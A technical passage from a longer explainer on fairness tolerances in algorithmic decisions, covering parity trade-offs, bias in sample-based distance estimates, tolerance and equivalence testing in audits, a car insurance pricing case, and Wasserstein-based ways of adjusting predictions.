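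But parity alone does not guarantee this benefit. In the records, everyone in the second group has the same 40% chance of success, so there is no reason to select the people with the feature. If the model selected the half without it, the error on the records would still be .40, but the error on true success would be .50, which is worse than with no parity requirement. Selecting a random half would give an error of .40 on true success, which is no improvement. Rychener and colleagues call their solution the optimal one without mentioning these ties. Without any parity requirement, a model that had no access to group membership would do as well as theirs. Averaged over both groups, the success rate in the records is 55% with the feature and 35% without it, so the model would select everyone who has it.

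In their other example, from the previous section, the firm can predict skill from grades only for younger applicants. Exact parity turns older applicants' salaries into a lottery and also makes younger applicants' salaries less accurate. If half of the applicants are older, the best rule under exact parity compresses all predictions into the range from ¼ to ¾, and the average squared error rises by half. A tolerance reduces this damage. If the firm moves everyone's prediction only halfway toward that rule, the original distance between the groups is halved, and the older applicants' lottery has half the spread it would have under exact parity.

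Rychener and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, at least one of the most accurate predictors satisfies parity exactly if group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond a person's other features. They note that the result extends to regression, and it explains the contrast between the two examples. In the example with biased records, the condition holds for real success but not for recorded success. In the salary example, it fails even for skill, because grades relate to skill differently in the two groups. An epsilon near zero is therefore easiest to defend when there is outside evidence that the records understate one group's success. When the model has less information about one group, a larger epsilon does less harm, but the firm would do better to find out about the older applicants' work experience.

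### Who should choose

We cannot get these judgments from statistics, so we need to ask who should make them. Developers know best how small a gap they can achieve, but they have no particular authority to decide how much one group should lose for the sake of accuracy, and their employers usually profit from a loose limit. The Office of Legal Counsel would leave much of the decision to employers, giving them wide latitude to define their business goals.

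In the United States, agencies chose the four-fifths figure. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 without setting a numerical limit, so the EEOC can now propose to withdraw the four-fifths rule without a new law. A legislature could set a more durable limit, but would find it harder to adjust for different jobs and stakes. Public bodies can also get fairness badly wrong. Makhlouf and colleagues recount that in 2020 the British exam regulator, Ofqual, used a model that gave nearly 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. The model disproportionately hurt students from working-class and disadvantaged communities.

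The most defensible arrangement is probably to divide the work between a public authority and firms. The authority would set the tolerance for each kind of decision when it chooses the distance, after hearing from the groups who stand to lose. A firm that exceeded the tolerance would have to justify its gap, as employers have had to do under Title VII. A firm within the tolerance would still have to publish its gap and adopt any equally good alternative that narrowed it, so that the tolerance would not become a target.

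## Measuring the distance from samples

An auditor who has the outcome of everyone a decision affected can calculate the distance between the groups. The auditor has to estimate it if only some of the outcomes are available, or if the criterion applies to the decision rule itself, which will also judge future applicants. For example, an employer may have rated only 100 people in each group, and the auditor would then estimate what share of each group would receive each rating in the long run. The true distance is the distance between the long-run distributions, and the measured distance is the distance between the samples.

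### Why the measured distance is usually too large

Suppose the rating system gives two groups the same distribution, R, and we draw 100 people from each. The share of people at each rating will differ between the samples by chance. Total variation adds up the sizes of these differences, so the measured distance averages about .11, which is more than the true distance of .10 between R and A. With 500 people per group the average is still .05, and with 10,000 it is .01.

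Rychener and colleagues prove that, for every integral probability metric, the distance measured from samples of any size is on average at least as large as the true distance. It is strictly larger on average if the groups have the same distribution and outcomes vary at all. Such a metric takes the largest gap between the groups over a family of functions. For any one function chosen in advance, the measured gap is right on average, but the function with the largest gap in a sample tends to be one whose gap is overstated by chance. A single sample can still give a distance that is too small.

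The bias grows with the number of groups. If ten groups of 100 people all have a true selection rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 15 percentage points on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that such measures can lead developers to try to fix disparities that do not exist, and that the common remedy of dropping small groups from the analysis may marginalize them further. The bootstrap, which estimates error by drawing new samples from the sample itself, does not solve the problem because it adds new chance differences to those already in the sample. The paper found that its intervals often miss the true value.

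In small samples, even the direction of a gap is unreliable. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained models to predict people's occupations from samples of different sizes. Most models recognized female surgeons less often than male ones, but some models trained on small samples recognized them more often. With the smallest training samples, of 10,000 people, the test data contained only 41 predicted surgeons.

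### What sampling does to each distance

The table shows the average measured distance between two groups whose scores are both distributed uniformly from 0 to 1, so the true distance is always zero.

| Distance | 100 per group | 500 per group | 2,500 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, raw scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation, 50 bins | .38 | .18 | .08 |
| Total variation, 10 bins | .17 | .08 | .03 |
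| Kolmogorov | .12 | .05 | .02 |
| W1 | .04 | .02 | .01 |

Total variation between two samples of continuous scores is always 1, because no two people have exactly the same score. The auditor has to sort the scores into bins or smooth them first, and the choice of bins affects the measured distance. For the earlier groups at .499 and .501, five equal bins give a distance of 0, while ten equal bins separate the groups and give 1. Coarser bins can only hide true differences, and finer bins add noise. A firm that picks its bins after seeing the data can choose ones that make the distance look small, so the auditor should fix them beforehand, preferably with borders at the cutoffs that later decisions are likely to use.

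The Kolmogorov distance needs no bins, and under exact parity its sampling distribution is the same for every continuous outcome distribution. With 500 people per group and exact parity, the measured distance exceeds .086 in only 5% of samples, which makes .086 the critical value for a test at the 5% level. But it exceeds .05 in more than half of samples, so an auditor who failed every firm with a measured distance above .05 would fail most firms of this size that had achieved perfect parity. Samples of this size are also too small to establish that the true distance is below .05. At a cut-off near the median, the standard margin of error for the gap is .052, so even a measured gap of zero would not rule out a true gap above .05.

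For W1, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when the outcome is a single number without extreme values, so halving it takes four times as many people. Extreme values can dominate a small sample. In a group of 100, one person who earns $1 million more than anybody in the other group adds at least $10,000 to W1. The error can shrink much more slowly when outcomes have several dimensions, such as pay, hours and bonuses. With d dimensions, where d is at least 3, the rate can be as slow as n to the power −1/d. In ten dimensions, halving the error can take about 1,000 times as many people.

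For the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), we can remove the bias. The obvious estimate of its square includes each person's similarity to themselves, which is as high as similarity can be, and so exaggerates how alike the members of a group are. Rychener and colleagues leave those pairs out:

estimate of MMD² = average K(x, x′) over pairs of different people in group 1 + the same average in group 2 − 2 × average K(x, y) over all pairs with one person from each group.

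The corrected estimate is right on average at any sample size above one per group. With a Gaussian kernel one band wide and 100 people per group, the uncorrected estimate averages .009 when both groups have distribution R, nearly as large as the true squared distance of .010 between R and A. The corrected estimate averages zero in that case, so it must sometimes be negative. The correction removes bias from the estimate of the squared distance, so a tolerance on MMD should be squared before the comparison. The same correction works for the energy distance.

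Small cells affect the maximum log-ratio most, because a cell that is empty in only one sample makes the log-ratio infinite. If an outcome has a true probability of 1% in both groups, and each sample has 100 people, there is a 46% chance that the estimate will be infinite despite perfect parity. With 500 people per group, the chance falls to 1%. The estimate can be imprecise even when no cell is empty. With 100 people per group, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2 between R and A in band 5 would typically run from about .7 to 5.6.

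Choosing samples cleverly has limited benefit. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, designed an auditor that chooses which cases to submit to a model. The number of queries it needs to estimate the gap in acceptance rates still grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, and they prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate.

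### Three different questions

An auditor can ask whether the data rule out exact parity, whether they show a distance above epsilon, or whether they show one below it. The table gives the answers for five lenders, using tests at the 5% level and a tolerance (epsilon) of .05 on the gap in approval rates.

| Lender | People per group | Approval rates | 90% interval for the gap | Exact parity ruled out | Shown to exceed .05 | Shown to be below .05 |
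|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% and 44% | −.06 to .18 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 2,000 | 50% and 44% | .03 to .09 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 2,000 | 50% and 40% | .07 to .13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 20,000 | 50% and 48% | .01 to .03 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | 5,000 | 50% and 49.5% | −.01 to .02 | No | No | Yes |

Lenders 1 and 5 both pass a test of exact parity, Lender 5 because it has a small gap and enough data to show it, and Lender 1 because it has so little data that its true gap could be 18 points. Lender 4 fails the test although its gap is well within the tolerance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) makes this criticism of audits that rely on significance tests. A firm that wants to pass such a test has a reason to supply as little data as possible.

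To test exact parity with any distance, an auditor can randomly shuffle the group labels many times and measure the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation for it. The upward bias doesn't invalidate the test because it also affects the shuffled distances.

The second question, whether the distance exceeds epsilon, suits a regulator that wants to penalize a firm. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, start by assuming that a group's disparity is between 0 and the tolerance, and declare a violation only if the data are incompatible with every value in that range. They set the critical value for a disparity at the tolerance, where a false accusation is most likely. In large samples, the risk of a false accusation is then 5% at the tolerance and close to zero below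 it. Their method also gives a lower confidence limit. A limit above the tolerance certifies a violation, while a limit between zero and the tolerance shows that there is a disparity but not that it is excessive. For early warnings, they offer other tests that catch more violations near the tolerance but raise more false alarms.

Their measure is the difference between a group's average and a reference value, such as the overall approval rate. The theory requires the auditor to know that value much more precisely than a sample of the same size could estimate it, so the auditor cannot use an overall rate computed from the audit sample. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a similar test for tolerances with an upper and a lower limit, which need not be symmetric. For instance, a regulator could allow a minority's approval rate to be up to ten percentage points above the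 majority's but only five below.

All these error rates assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result has a 14% chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that most existing tests assume a fixed dataset and an exact hypothesis. It develops a sequential test that includes a tolerance and is designed for auditors who can make only a limited number of queries.

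### Showing that a tolerance is met

For the third question, the auditor has to start by assuming that the firm violates the tolerance. Huang and Hooker borrow a method from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that it works nearly the same as the original, and failing to detect a difference is not enough. For a gap in rates, the auditor runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the gap is ε or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −ε or less. The firm passes only if the auditor can reject both. With each test at the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the entire 90% confidence interval lies between −ε and ε, and a firm that violates the tolerance has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

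*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) applied this reasoning to software that helps decide whether an insurer will cover a treatment. Anterior compared error rates between groups of patients and set a tolerance of five percentage points, the smallest difference it considered material. It counted two groups as equivalent only if a 95% interval for the difference fell entirely within the tolerance, a slightly stricter test than using the usual 90% interval.

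The method also works for distances that are the largest of many gaps, such as the Kolmogorov distance. This distance is below ε only if the gap is below ε at every cut-off, so the auditor can run the pair of tests at every cut-off and pass the firm only if it passes them all. The auditor doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. If the true distance exceeds ε, the gap exceeds ε at some cut-off, where the firm has at most about a 5% chance of passing, so its chance of passing at every cut-off is no higher. With 2,500 people per group and a tolerance of .05, a firm with perfect parity would pass at least two times in three. For scores between 0 and 1, W1 is never larger than the Kolmogorov distance, so a pass also certifies W1 at the same tolerance.

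For total variation over five bands, the auditor checks every set of bands. Suppose the tolerance is .15 and the samples match R and A exactly. The hardest set to pass is bands 1, 2 and 4, which contain 50% of R and 60% of A. With 100 people per group, the upper limit for the gap between those shares is .215, so the employer fails to show compliance, but with 1,000 per group the limit is .136 and the employer passes.

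Checking a ratio takes much more data when the outcome is rare. To certify that one group's rate is at most 1.25 times the other's, an auditor needs about 110 people per group if both measured rates are 50%, and about 10,800 if both are 1%. If a regulator sets a ratio limit for rare outcomes, few firms will probably ever have enough data to prove they meet it.

The verdict on Lenders 1 and 2 depends on who bears the burden of proof. A firm with few applicants will almost always pass if the regulator must prove a violation, and almost always fail if the firm must prove compliance. Huang and Hooker therefore allow three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The third seems right for such a firm, provided the auditor then collects more data. When a computer model makes the decisions, the auditor can often do this by running the model on additional real profiles, without waiting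 for new applicants.

### Car insurance in minority neighborhoods

Ritov and colleagues tested conditional parity on 98,441 car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and differed only in her zip code. Insurers justify higher prices in minority neighborhoods by citing a higher risk of accidents, so the researchers checked whether prices still depended on a zip code's minority share among zip codes with the same risk. They measured risk by the amount insurers paid out in liability claims per insured car.

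Risk and minority share are both continuous, so there are no ready-made strata to compare. Ritov and colleagues used a kernel test that Zhang and others had developed in 2012. Write x for the price, a for the minority share and z for the risk. Conditional parity holds if

the average over z of h(z) × cov( f(x), g(a) | z ) is zero

for every f, g and h in sufficiently rich families of functions. The functions f and g let the test detect any kind of dependence, such as prices that vary more in minority areas without being higher on average. The function h gives different weights to different levels of risk, so that overcharging at low risk cannot cancel undercharging at high risk. The test statistic combines all these covariances into a single number, which is zero in the long run only under conditional parity.

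In California, the test rejected parity for seven of nine insurers, each with a p-value below .001. It did not reject parity for Berkshire Hathaway (p = .488) or Mercury (p = .925). It rejected parity for all eight insurers tested in Texas and all 15 tested in Illinois, where the researchers left out Chicago because of a local pricing law.

Ritov and colleagues also compared the 145 California zip codes that the state calls "underserved" with the rest. For Progressive, the p-value rose from below .001 to .365. They then split zip codes by whether the minority share was above a threshold. Progressive's prices passed at thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, failed at 40%, 50% and 60%, passed at 70% and 80%, and failed at 90%. An auditor who turns a continuous attribute into two groups can thus miss a dependence within each group, and a firm that chooses the threshold can pick one at which its prices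 pass.

These p-values come from tests of exact parity and do not measure the size of the differences. Ritov and colleagues estimated that white customers of one insurer, Garrison, paid $1.54 less than risk alone would predict and other customers paid $1.65 more. The estimate rests on the unrealistic assumption that Garrison insured the same number of cars in every zip code. A gap of about $3 might be well within a sensible tolerance, even though the regression behind it was significant at the .001 level. The high p-values for Mercury and Berkshire Hathaway do not establish parity either. The risk figures cover all drivers in a zip code, not just drivers like the teacher, so some of the remaining differences may reflect risks that the data do not capture.

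Huang and Hooker report larger differences for 34 Illinois insurers. All 34 failed a test of conditional parity that allows a tolerance, and premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk. They describe this as an illustration of their method and not a definitive audit, because the data are by zip code and only approximate customers' race.

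They also found a fault in how audits usually calculate margins of error. A typical audit fits a straight-line formula to an insurer's prices and treats the errors as random noise. But a pricing algorithm always gives the same price for the same profile, so the errors arise because the formula doesn't match the algorithm, and they vary systematically with the customer's characteristics. Correcting for this raised some margins of error and lowered others, by a factor of up to 2.6. The correction mattered most in a test of whether a rating factor acts as a proxy for race. The standard calculation flagged none of the 34 insurers, while the corrected one showed a significant effect for all of them, and for 16 the effect also exceeded the tolerance.

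### Projection tests

Another family of tests measures the smallest shift in people's characteristics, in Wasserstein distance, that would make the model's decisions satisfy the fairness criterion. If that shift is larger than chance would explain, the test rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair.

*A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (2020) introduced the approach for criteria that condition on the true outcome, and tested only exact fairness. *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (2021) extended it to more group criteria, to yes-or-no decisions without smoothing, and to fairness within a tolerance. Chen and colleagues added a minimum average benefit, so their test rejects a rule if the disparity is too large or the benefit is too small. They set a cautious critical value, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level but misses more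 violations. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* applied the method to models that predict a number, partly because shuffling tests are slow on large datasets.

The size of the shift does not measure the size of the disparity. For the groups at .499 and .501, a cut-off of .5 produces a gap of 100 points in approval rates, but moving people by .002 gives both groups the same decisions. The shift also depends on how the auditor measures distance between people, such as how many years of work experience count as much as $1,000 of income. Because these tests start from the assumption that the rule is fair, or fair within the tolerance, passing one does not show that the rule meets the tolerance.

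### Thin strata

Measuring conditional parity requires dividing the sample into strata, which makes the problems of small samples worse. Suppose an employer promotes half of the staff in every job title, regardless of group, and an auditor samples 1,000 people from each of two groups, spread evenly over 50 titles, so that each title has 20 people from each group. The measured gap within a title will average 13 percentage points, and the largest of the 50 gaps will be around 40 points. If the auditor merges the titles into five grades, the average gap falls to 4 points and the largest to about 8. But merging titles can also create or hide a gap, as pooling the departments did at Berkeley.

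*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) measures the distance within each stratum and combines the distances, for example as a weighted average. This uses the whole sample and works for continuous scores. But it needs several people from each group in every stratum, and because distances are never negative, the upward biases of all the strata add up. In the example with 50 titles, the average distance would be 13 points even under perfect parity.

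An average of signed gaps has no such bias. If one group trailed by 10 points in every title, no single title would provide convincing evidence, but the average gap over all 50 would have a standard error of only 2.2 points. But gaps in opposite directions would cancel, so the auditor should also report a measure that ignores sign.

Strata that contain only one group allow no comparison, and the definition used by Ghassemi and colleagues skips them. An employer could therefore avoid scrutiny by using job titles so narrow that each applies to only one group. An auditor should report what share of each group falls in strata where a comparison was possible.

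### When the population changes

A passing result applies only to the population that supplied the sample. If different people apply next year, the same rule can produce a different distance between the groups. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, propose certifying the worst disparity in any population within a chosen Wasserstein distance, δ, of the sample. The certificate holds if that disparity is at most ε.

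The calculation is simplest when no individual's characteristics can shift by more than δ. Suppose a lender approves scores of .5 or above, and accepts 50% of one group and 46% of another. In the first group, 3% of people miss the cut-off by less than .01, and in the second, 3% clear it by less than .01. If scores can shift by .01, the first group's rate could rise to 53% and the second's could fall to 43%. The current gap of .04 is within a tolerance of .05, but the worst-case gap is .10.

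Ehyaei and colleagues also give a quick upper limit on the worst case. They divide the share of all applicants who are near the cut-off by the smaller group's share of the population, then add the result to the current gap. If 2% of applicants are near the cut-off, this adds .04 when the two groups are equal in size and .20 when the minority is 10% of the population, because everyone near the cut-off might belong to the minority. A certificate is therefore much harder to get when the minority is small.

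The same method can account for sampling error, because the true population is likely to lie near the sample. The auditor adds to δ a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Using data about applicants for home equity loans, Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 people and compared the worst-case disparity in each sample with the disparity in the full dataset. The worst-case disparity was usually larger, as the theory predicts. But the margin depends on constants that are hard to determine in practice, and the auditor cannot tell from the data how large a future shift to allow for.

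The certificate also doesn't cover changes in the share of the population in each group or the share of each group with each true outcome, because Ehyaei and colleagues hold both fixed. Suppose 80% of each group would repay a loan, and a lender approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. The lender then approves 76% of each group. If a recession reduces the share who would repay to 60% in one group, that group's approval rate falls to 62%, 14 points below the other's. No choice of δ covers this case, so the lender would need a new audit.

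## Adjusting a model to meet the tolerance

When the distance between two groups' predictions exceeds the tolerance, the developer has to change some predictions. Many changes would bring the groups close enough, and developers generally want the one that reduces accuracy the least. The choice of distance determines which change that is, and therefore who gets a new prediction.

Wang and colleagues solve this problem for models that predict a number, such as a salary. They look for the predictions with the smallest expected error among those that keep every pair of groups within ε of each other in W1, W2 or W-infinity. The developer first trains a model with no fairness requirement, then applies it to a separate set of people, the calibration sample, and sorts each group's predictions to get its quantile function. The developer then moves the quantile functions closer together until they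 meet the tolerance. For a new person, the developer finds the rank of the original prediction within that person's group and uses the adjusted value at that rank, so the adjustment never reverses the order of two people in the same group.

### A fixed average and a smaller gap

Suppose there are two groups, with shares r₁ and r₂ of the population, and we measure error by its square. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the groups' quantile functions after the adjustment. At each rank, we can describe them by their weighted average and their gap:

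average = r₁Q₁ + r₂Q₂, gap = Q₁ − Q₂.

This loses no information, because Q₁ is the average plus r₂ times the gap, and Q₂ is the average minus r₁ times the gap. If we substitute these expressions into the squared error and multiply out, the terms that mix the average with the gap cancel. If the original predictions were the best possible, the adjustment adds

(change in the average)² + r₁r₂ × (change in the gap)²

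to the error, with both squares averaged over all ranks. The Wasserstein distances depend only on the gap. Changing the average would therefore add error without bringing the groups any closer, so the best adjustment leaves the average alone at every rank. The developer only has to find the gap curve that meets the tolerance and is closest to the original one.

This also determines how the two groups share the adjustment. If the gap at some rank narrows by $1,000, predictions at that rank move by r₂ × $1,000 for the first group and r₁ × $1,000 for the second. If the groups are the same size, both move by $500. If the second group is a tenth of the population, its predictions move by $900 and the majority's by $100, because changing a few predictions by a large amount adds less total error than changing many. Most of the adjustment therefore falls on the minority, raising its predictions if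 they were lower than the majority's and reducing them if they were higher.

### Three ways to shrink the gap

If the original distance is already within the tolerance, nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula for the new gap depends on which distance is used, as follows.

| Distance | New gap at each rank | Name |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Subtract the same amount from the size of every gap, and set gaps smaller than that amount to zero | Soft-thresholding |
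| W2 | Multiply every gap by ε ÷ the original W2 | Scaling |
| W-infinity | Reduce every gap larger than ε to ε, and leave the others alone | Clipping |

The W1 rule subtracts the amount that makes the average gap equal ε. Under all three rules, a group that was ahead at a given rank is never behind afterwards. Wang and colleagues prove that the adjusted predictions stay in order within each group and, at each rank, lie between the two groups' original predictions.

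Suppose a model predicts salaries for two groups of equal size, and everyone in the same quarter of a group gets the same prediction. The table shows the predictions and the gaps in thousands of dollars. In each of the last three columns, the developer has halved one distance.

| Rank within group | First group | Second group | Original gap | Gap with W1 halved | Gap with W2 halved | Gap with W-infinity halved |
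|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 41 | 40 | 1 | 0 | .5 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 51 | 50 | 1 | 0 | .5 | 1 |
| Third quarter | 61 | 60 | 1 | 0 | .5 | 1 |
| Top quarter | 85 | 80 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The original distances are 2 in W1, 2.65 in W2 and 5 in W-infinity. Under W1, everyone in the second group gains $500. Under W2, the top quarter of that group gains $1,250 and everyone else in it gains $250. Under W-infinity, the top quarter gains $1,250 and nobody else in the group gains. Members of the first group lose the same amounts at the same ranks.

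These patterns arise because squared error penalizes large moves heavily. In W1, a dollar off any gap reduces the distance equally, so the plan with the least error takes the same amount off each gap. In W2, large gaps contribute disproportionately to the distance, so moving the top quarter farther is worth the extra error. W-infinity is the largest gap, so changing any other gap would add error without reducing the distance.

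The second group's average gain is $500 under both W1 and W2, so the choice between them affects only how its members share that gain. An employer worried about low-paid staff might prefer W1 here, since it closes the gap for the lower three quarters of the group. But W1 leaves a gap of $4,000 in the top quarter, where the gap was largest to begin with. If the $5,000 gap had been in the bottom quarter instead, W2 and W-infinity would have helped the lowest paid most.

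Exact parity would add 1.75 to the squared error in this example. Halving the distance adds .25 under W1, .44 under W2 and .39 under W-infinity. Scaling every gap by half halves all three distances and adds a quarter as much squared error as exact parity. The smallest increase in squared error that halves any one of the distances is therefore at most a quarter of the increase from exact parity.

The three rules sometimes give the same result. In the employer's ratings, groups R and A are level or one band apart at every rank, so halving any of the three distances reduces each one-band gap to half a band. If the groups are the same size, a person in A rated 2 whose counterpart in R is rated 3 would move to 2.25, and the counterpart would move to 2.75. The employer would need fractional ratings to use this result, because rounding to whole bands would restore the original gap.

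With more than two groups, the best adjustment still preserves the weighted average at every rank. For W-infinity, the developer chooses an interval of width ε at each rank and moves any group's prediction outside it to the nearest endpoint. W1 and W2 generally have no such formula, because moving one group changes its distance to all the others, so Wang and colleagues use a numerical method. The earlier rule, which keeps every group within ε/2 of the average, is simpler but stricter.

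### The cost of the last half

The formula for added error shows why a small tolerance can save a lot of accuracy. If the W2 rule leaves a share k of the original distance, it adds (1 − k)² of the error that exact parity would add. Three quarters of the error added by exact parity therefore comes from removing the second half of the distance.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on simulated data with 2,000 people in two equal groups, running each simulation 50 times. They trained a separate random forest for each group on 40% of the people, calibrated the adjustment on 30% and tested it on the remaining 30%. In the first simulation, the groups differed across nearly all ranks. In the second, some members of one group also got a boost, which widened the gap near the top. In the first simulation, halving W2 on the calibration sample removed almost half of the distance on the test sample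 and raised the error about a quarter as much as exact parity did, as the formula predicts. The table gives the average squared errors when each rule halves its own distance.

| Rule | Groups differ throughout | Groups differ more at the top |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1.56 | 1.72 |
| W2 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| W-infinity | 1.39 | 1.42 |

The standard errors are about .02, so the difference between W1 and W2 is negligible in the first simulation and small in the second. Halving W-infinity is a much weaker requirement than halving W1 or W2, which makes W-infinity look better than it is. In a typical run of the second simulation, clipping left about 62% of ranks unchanged.

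A third simulation had 3,000 people in three groups, making up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population. The smallest group had the lowest outcomes and the largest group the highest. When the tolerance was half of the largest original W2 distance, the smallest group's predictions moved by 1.58 on average (root mean square) and the largest group's by .54. Most of this difference comes from group size, since the largest group has two and a half times as many members as the smallest and so should move roughly two fifths as far. The middle group was already close enough to both of the others at this tolerance. The squared error was 3.67 under exact parity, 1.78 at half tolerance and 1.14 at full tolerance, so half tolerance avoided about 75% of the error that exact parity added.

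Wang and colleagues also clipped the scores of a yes-or-no classifier on simulated data. Reducing the W-infinity distance between the groups' scores by 35% lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%. Requiring exact parity on the calibration sample lowered accuracy to 70.2%.

### Incomes in California

In a test on real data, Wang and colleagues used the 2018 American Community Survey to predict the logarithm of personal income for 207,019 adults in California from nine characteristics, including education, occupation and weekly hours. Race defined the groups but was not one of the nine characteristics. The unadjusted model explained 58.2% of the variation in log income on the test data. The distance between its predictions for white and non-white adults was .187 in W1, so predicted incomes at the same rank within each group differed by about 20% on average.

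Exact parity on the calibration sample reduced the distance on the test data by more than 90%, while the share of variation explained fell by only 0.78 percentage points. With the tolerance set to about half of the original distance, the model recovered 61.6% of this loss under W1 and 61.4% under W2. This is less than the formula implies, partly because every adjusted model loses some accuracy by converting predictions to ranks and back. The unadjusted model skips this step. When the loss is measured from the loosest adjusted model instead, the half-tolerance model recovers about 69% of it.

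W1 and W2 gave almost identical results at every tolerance. Wang and colleagues conclude that in this example the size of the tolerance mattered more than the choice between these two rules. This is probably because the gap was nearly the same at every rank. W2 was .190, barely more than W1, and the two are equal only when all gaps have the same size. In that case, subtracting a constant and scaling do the same thing. The result is therefore weak evidence about models in which the gap is concentrated at the top or bottom, as in the salary example.

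A second analysis compared white, Black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three quarters of the calibration sample, but the largest distance at every tolerance was between Black and Asian adults. An analyst who compared each minority only with the white majority would have missed this distance. Adjusting the model to exact parity on the calibration sample reduced the largest distance on the test data from .279 to .082 and lowered explained variation by one percentage point.

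The adjusted quantile functions met the tolerance almost perfectly on the calibration sample, but the remaining .082 illustrates the problem with estimating these functions and the ranks from one sample and then applying them to other people. A developer who has to meet a legal tolerance should therefore aim for a smaller one during calibration and check the result on new data.

The census results also come from a single random split of the data, as do the results for three simulated groups and for the classifier, so we don't know how much they would vary across splits. The model treated the survey's numerical codes for occupations and other categories as quantities, which may have made its predictions worse.

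A more basic limitation is that the rule requires each person's group as an input. Two people with identical qualifications can get different predictions because they belong to different groups. Setting separate cut-offs by race is a simple case of the same approach, and the Office of Legal Counsel considers it discriminatory. Some developers also don't know applicants' race because they never ask for it.

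### Penalties in place of bounds

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, replace the limit with a penalty. They minimize the prediction error plus λ times a measure of the distance between two groups, where a larger λ puts more weight on parity. If the measure is the square of W2 and the model knows each person's group, the best solution multiplies every gap by

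r₁r₂ ÷ (r₁r₂ + λ).

This is the scaling rule again, with a different way of choosing the multiplier. A weight of λ = .25 halves the gap between two groups of equal size, whether the gap starts at $1,000 or $20,000. If one group is a tenth of the population, the same weight leaves about a quarter of the gap. A fixed penalty therefore removes a proportion of the gap, like the relative targets discussed earlier, so a developer who has to meet an absolute tolerance must choose λ for each dataset.

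Generali Lince and colleagues also consider total variation, which leads to a very different adjustment. The method pairs members of the two groups and gives both partners the same prediction if the resulting loss, r₁r₂ × (gap)², is less than the penalty λ for leaving them unequal. Otherwise it leaves both predictions alone. In the salary example, measured in thousands of dollars, the loss from equalizing a pair is .25 in each of the lower three quarters and 6.25 in the top quarter. With λ = 1, the gaps become 0, 0, 0 and 5. The people with the largest disparity get no help because the total variation penalty is the same whether the partners are one dollar or $5,000 apart.

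Their main advance is a version that doesn't need the person's group when it makes a prediction. They show that guessing the group from the other characteristics and applying that group's correction generally fails to produce parity. Their method instead adjusts a prediction more when the person's characteristics are stronger evidence of their group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the method pairs a person whose characteristics identify the first group with certainty with a person whose characteristics indicate the second group with 75% probability. With the squared W2 penalty and λ = 1, the first person's prediction moves half of the way toward the second person's, and the second person's moves a quarter of the way toward the first's.

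Generali Lince and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed existing ones on data about law students and about crime in US communities. So far the theory covers only two groups. The method does not take anyone's group as an input, but it infers group membership from other characteristics, so someone who objects to treating people according to race may object to this too.

### Training with a penalty

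A developer can also include the penalty in the original training, so the model learns to predict accurately and to treat groups alike at the same time. Rychener and colleagues do this with the energy distance, mainly because it suits the way developers train large models.

Developers usually train such models by stochastic gradient descent. The computer draws a small batch of people, calculates which small change to the model would reduce the error on that batch, makes the change and draws another batch. Errors in individual steps tend to cancel out if each step is right on average. But the distance measured in a small sample is too large on average, as explained earlier, and in a batch of four people it is far too large. At every step, the computer would then correct a disparity that is partly due to which people happened to be drawn.

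The corrected estimate from the previous section removes this bias. It requires at least two people from each group, so Rychener and colleagues keep adding people to a batch until it has them. This makes some batches unrepresentative of the population, because a batch extended to include a second member of a minority always ends with one. They therefore also reweight the prediction errors, and prove that each step is then right on average. With a fixed dataset, the computer can draw a set number of people from each group instead.

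In one simulation, the relationship to be learned changed after every 2,000 people. With batches of four, the uncorrected method stopped improving after about 500 people, when its error was still fairly high. With batches of 50, it reached a low error, but slowly. The corrected method was fast and accurate with batches of four. On survey data about drug use, batch size strongly affected the accuracy and fairness of the uncorrected method but made little difference to the corrected one.

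Rychener and colleagues (2022) then compared the corrected method with several others of the time. They varied the weight of the penalty, plotted prediction quality against the Kolmogorov distance between the groups, and scored each method by the area under the curve, where higher is better. The table covers linear models for the regression tasks and neural networks for the classification tasks.

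| Task | Score | Score of best rival | Training time | Rival's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics grades (regression) | .624 | .531 | 4 s | 1.5 s |
| Portuguese grades (regression) | .733 | .679 | 6 s | 5 s |
| Crime rates (regression) | .517 | .503 | 11 s | 168 s |
| Drug use (classification) | .823 | .825 | 7 s | 416 s |
| Crime rates (classification) | .829 | .829 | 8 s | 217 s |
| Reoffending, COMPAS data (classification) | .661 | .666 | 10 s | 2,299 s |
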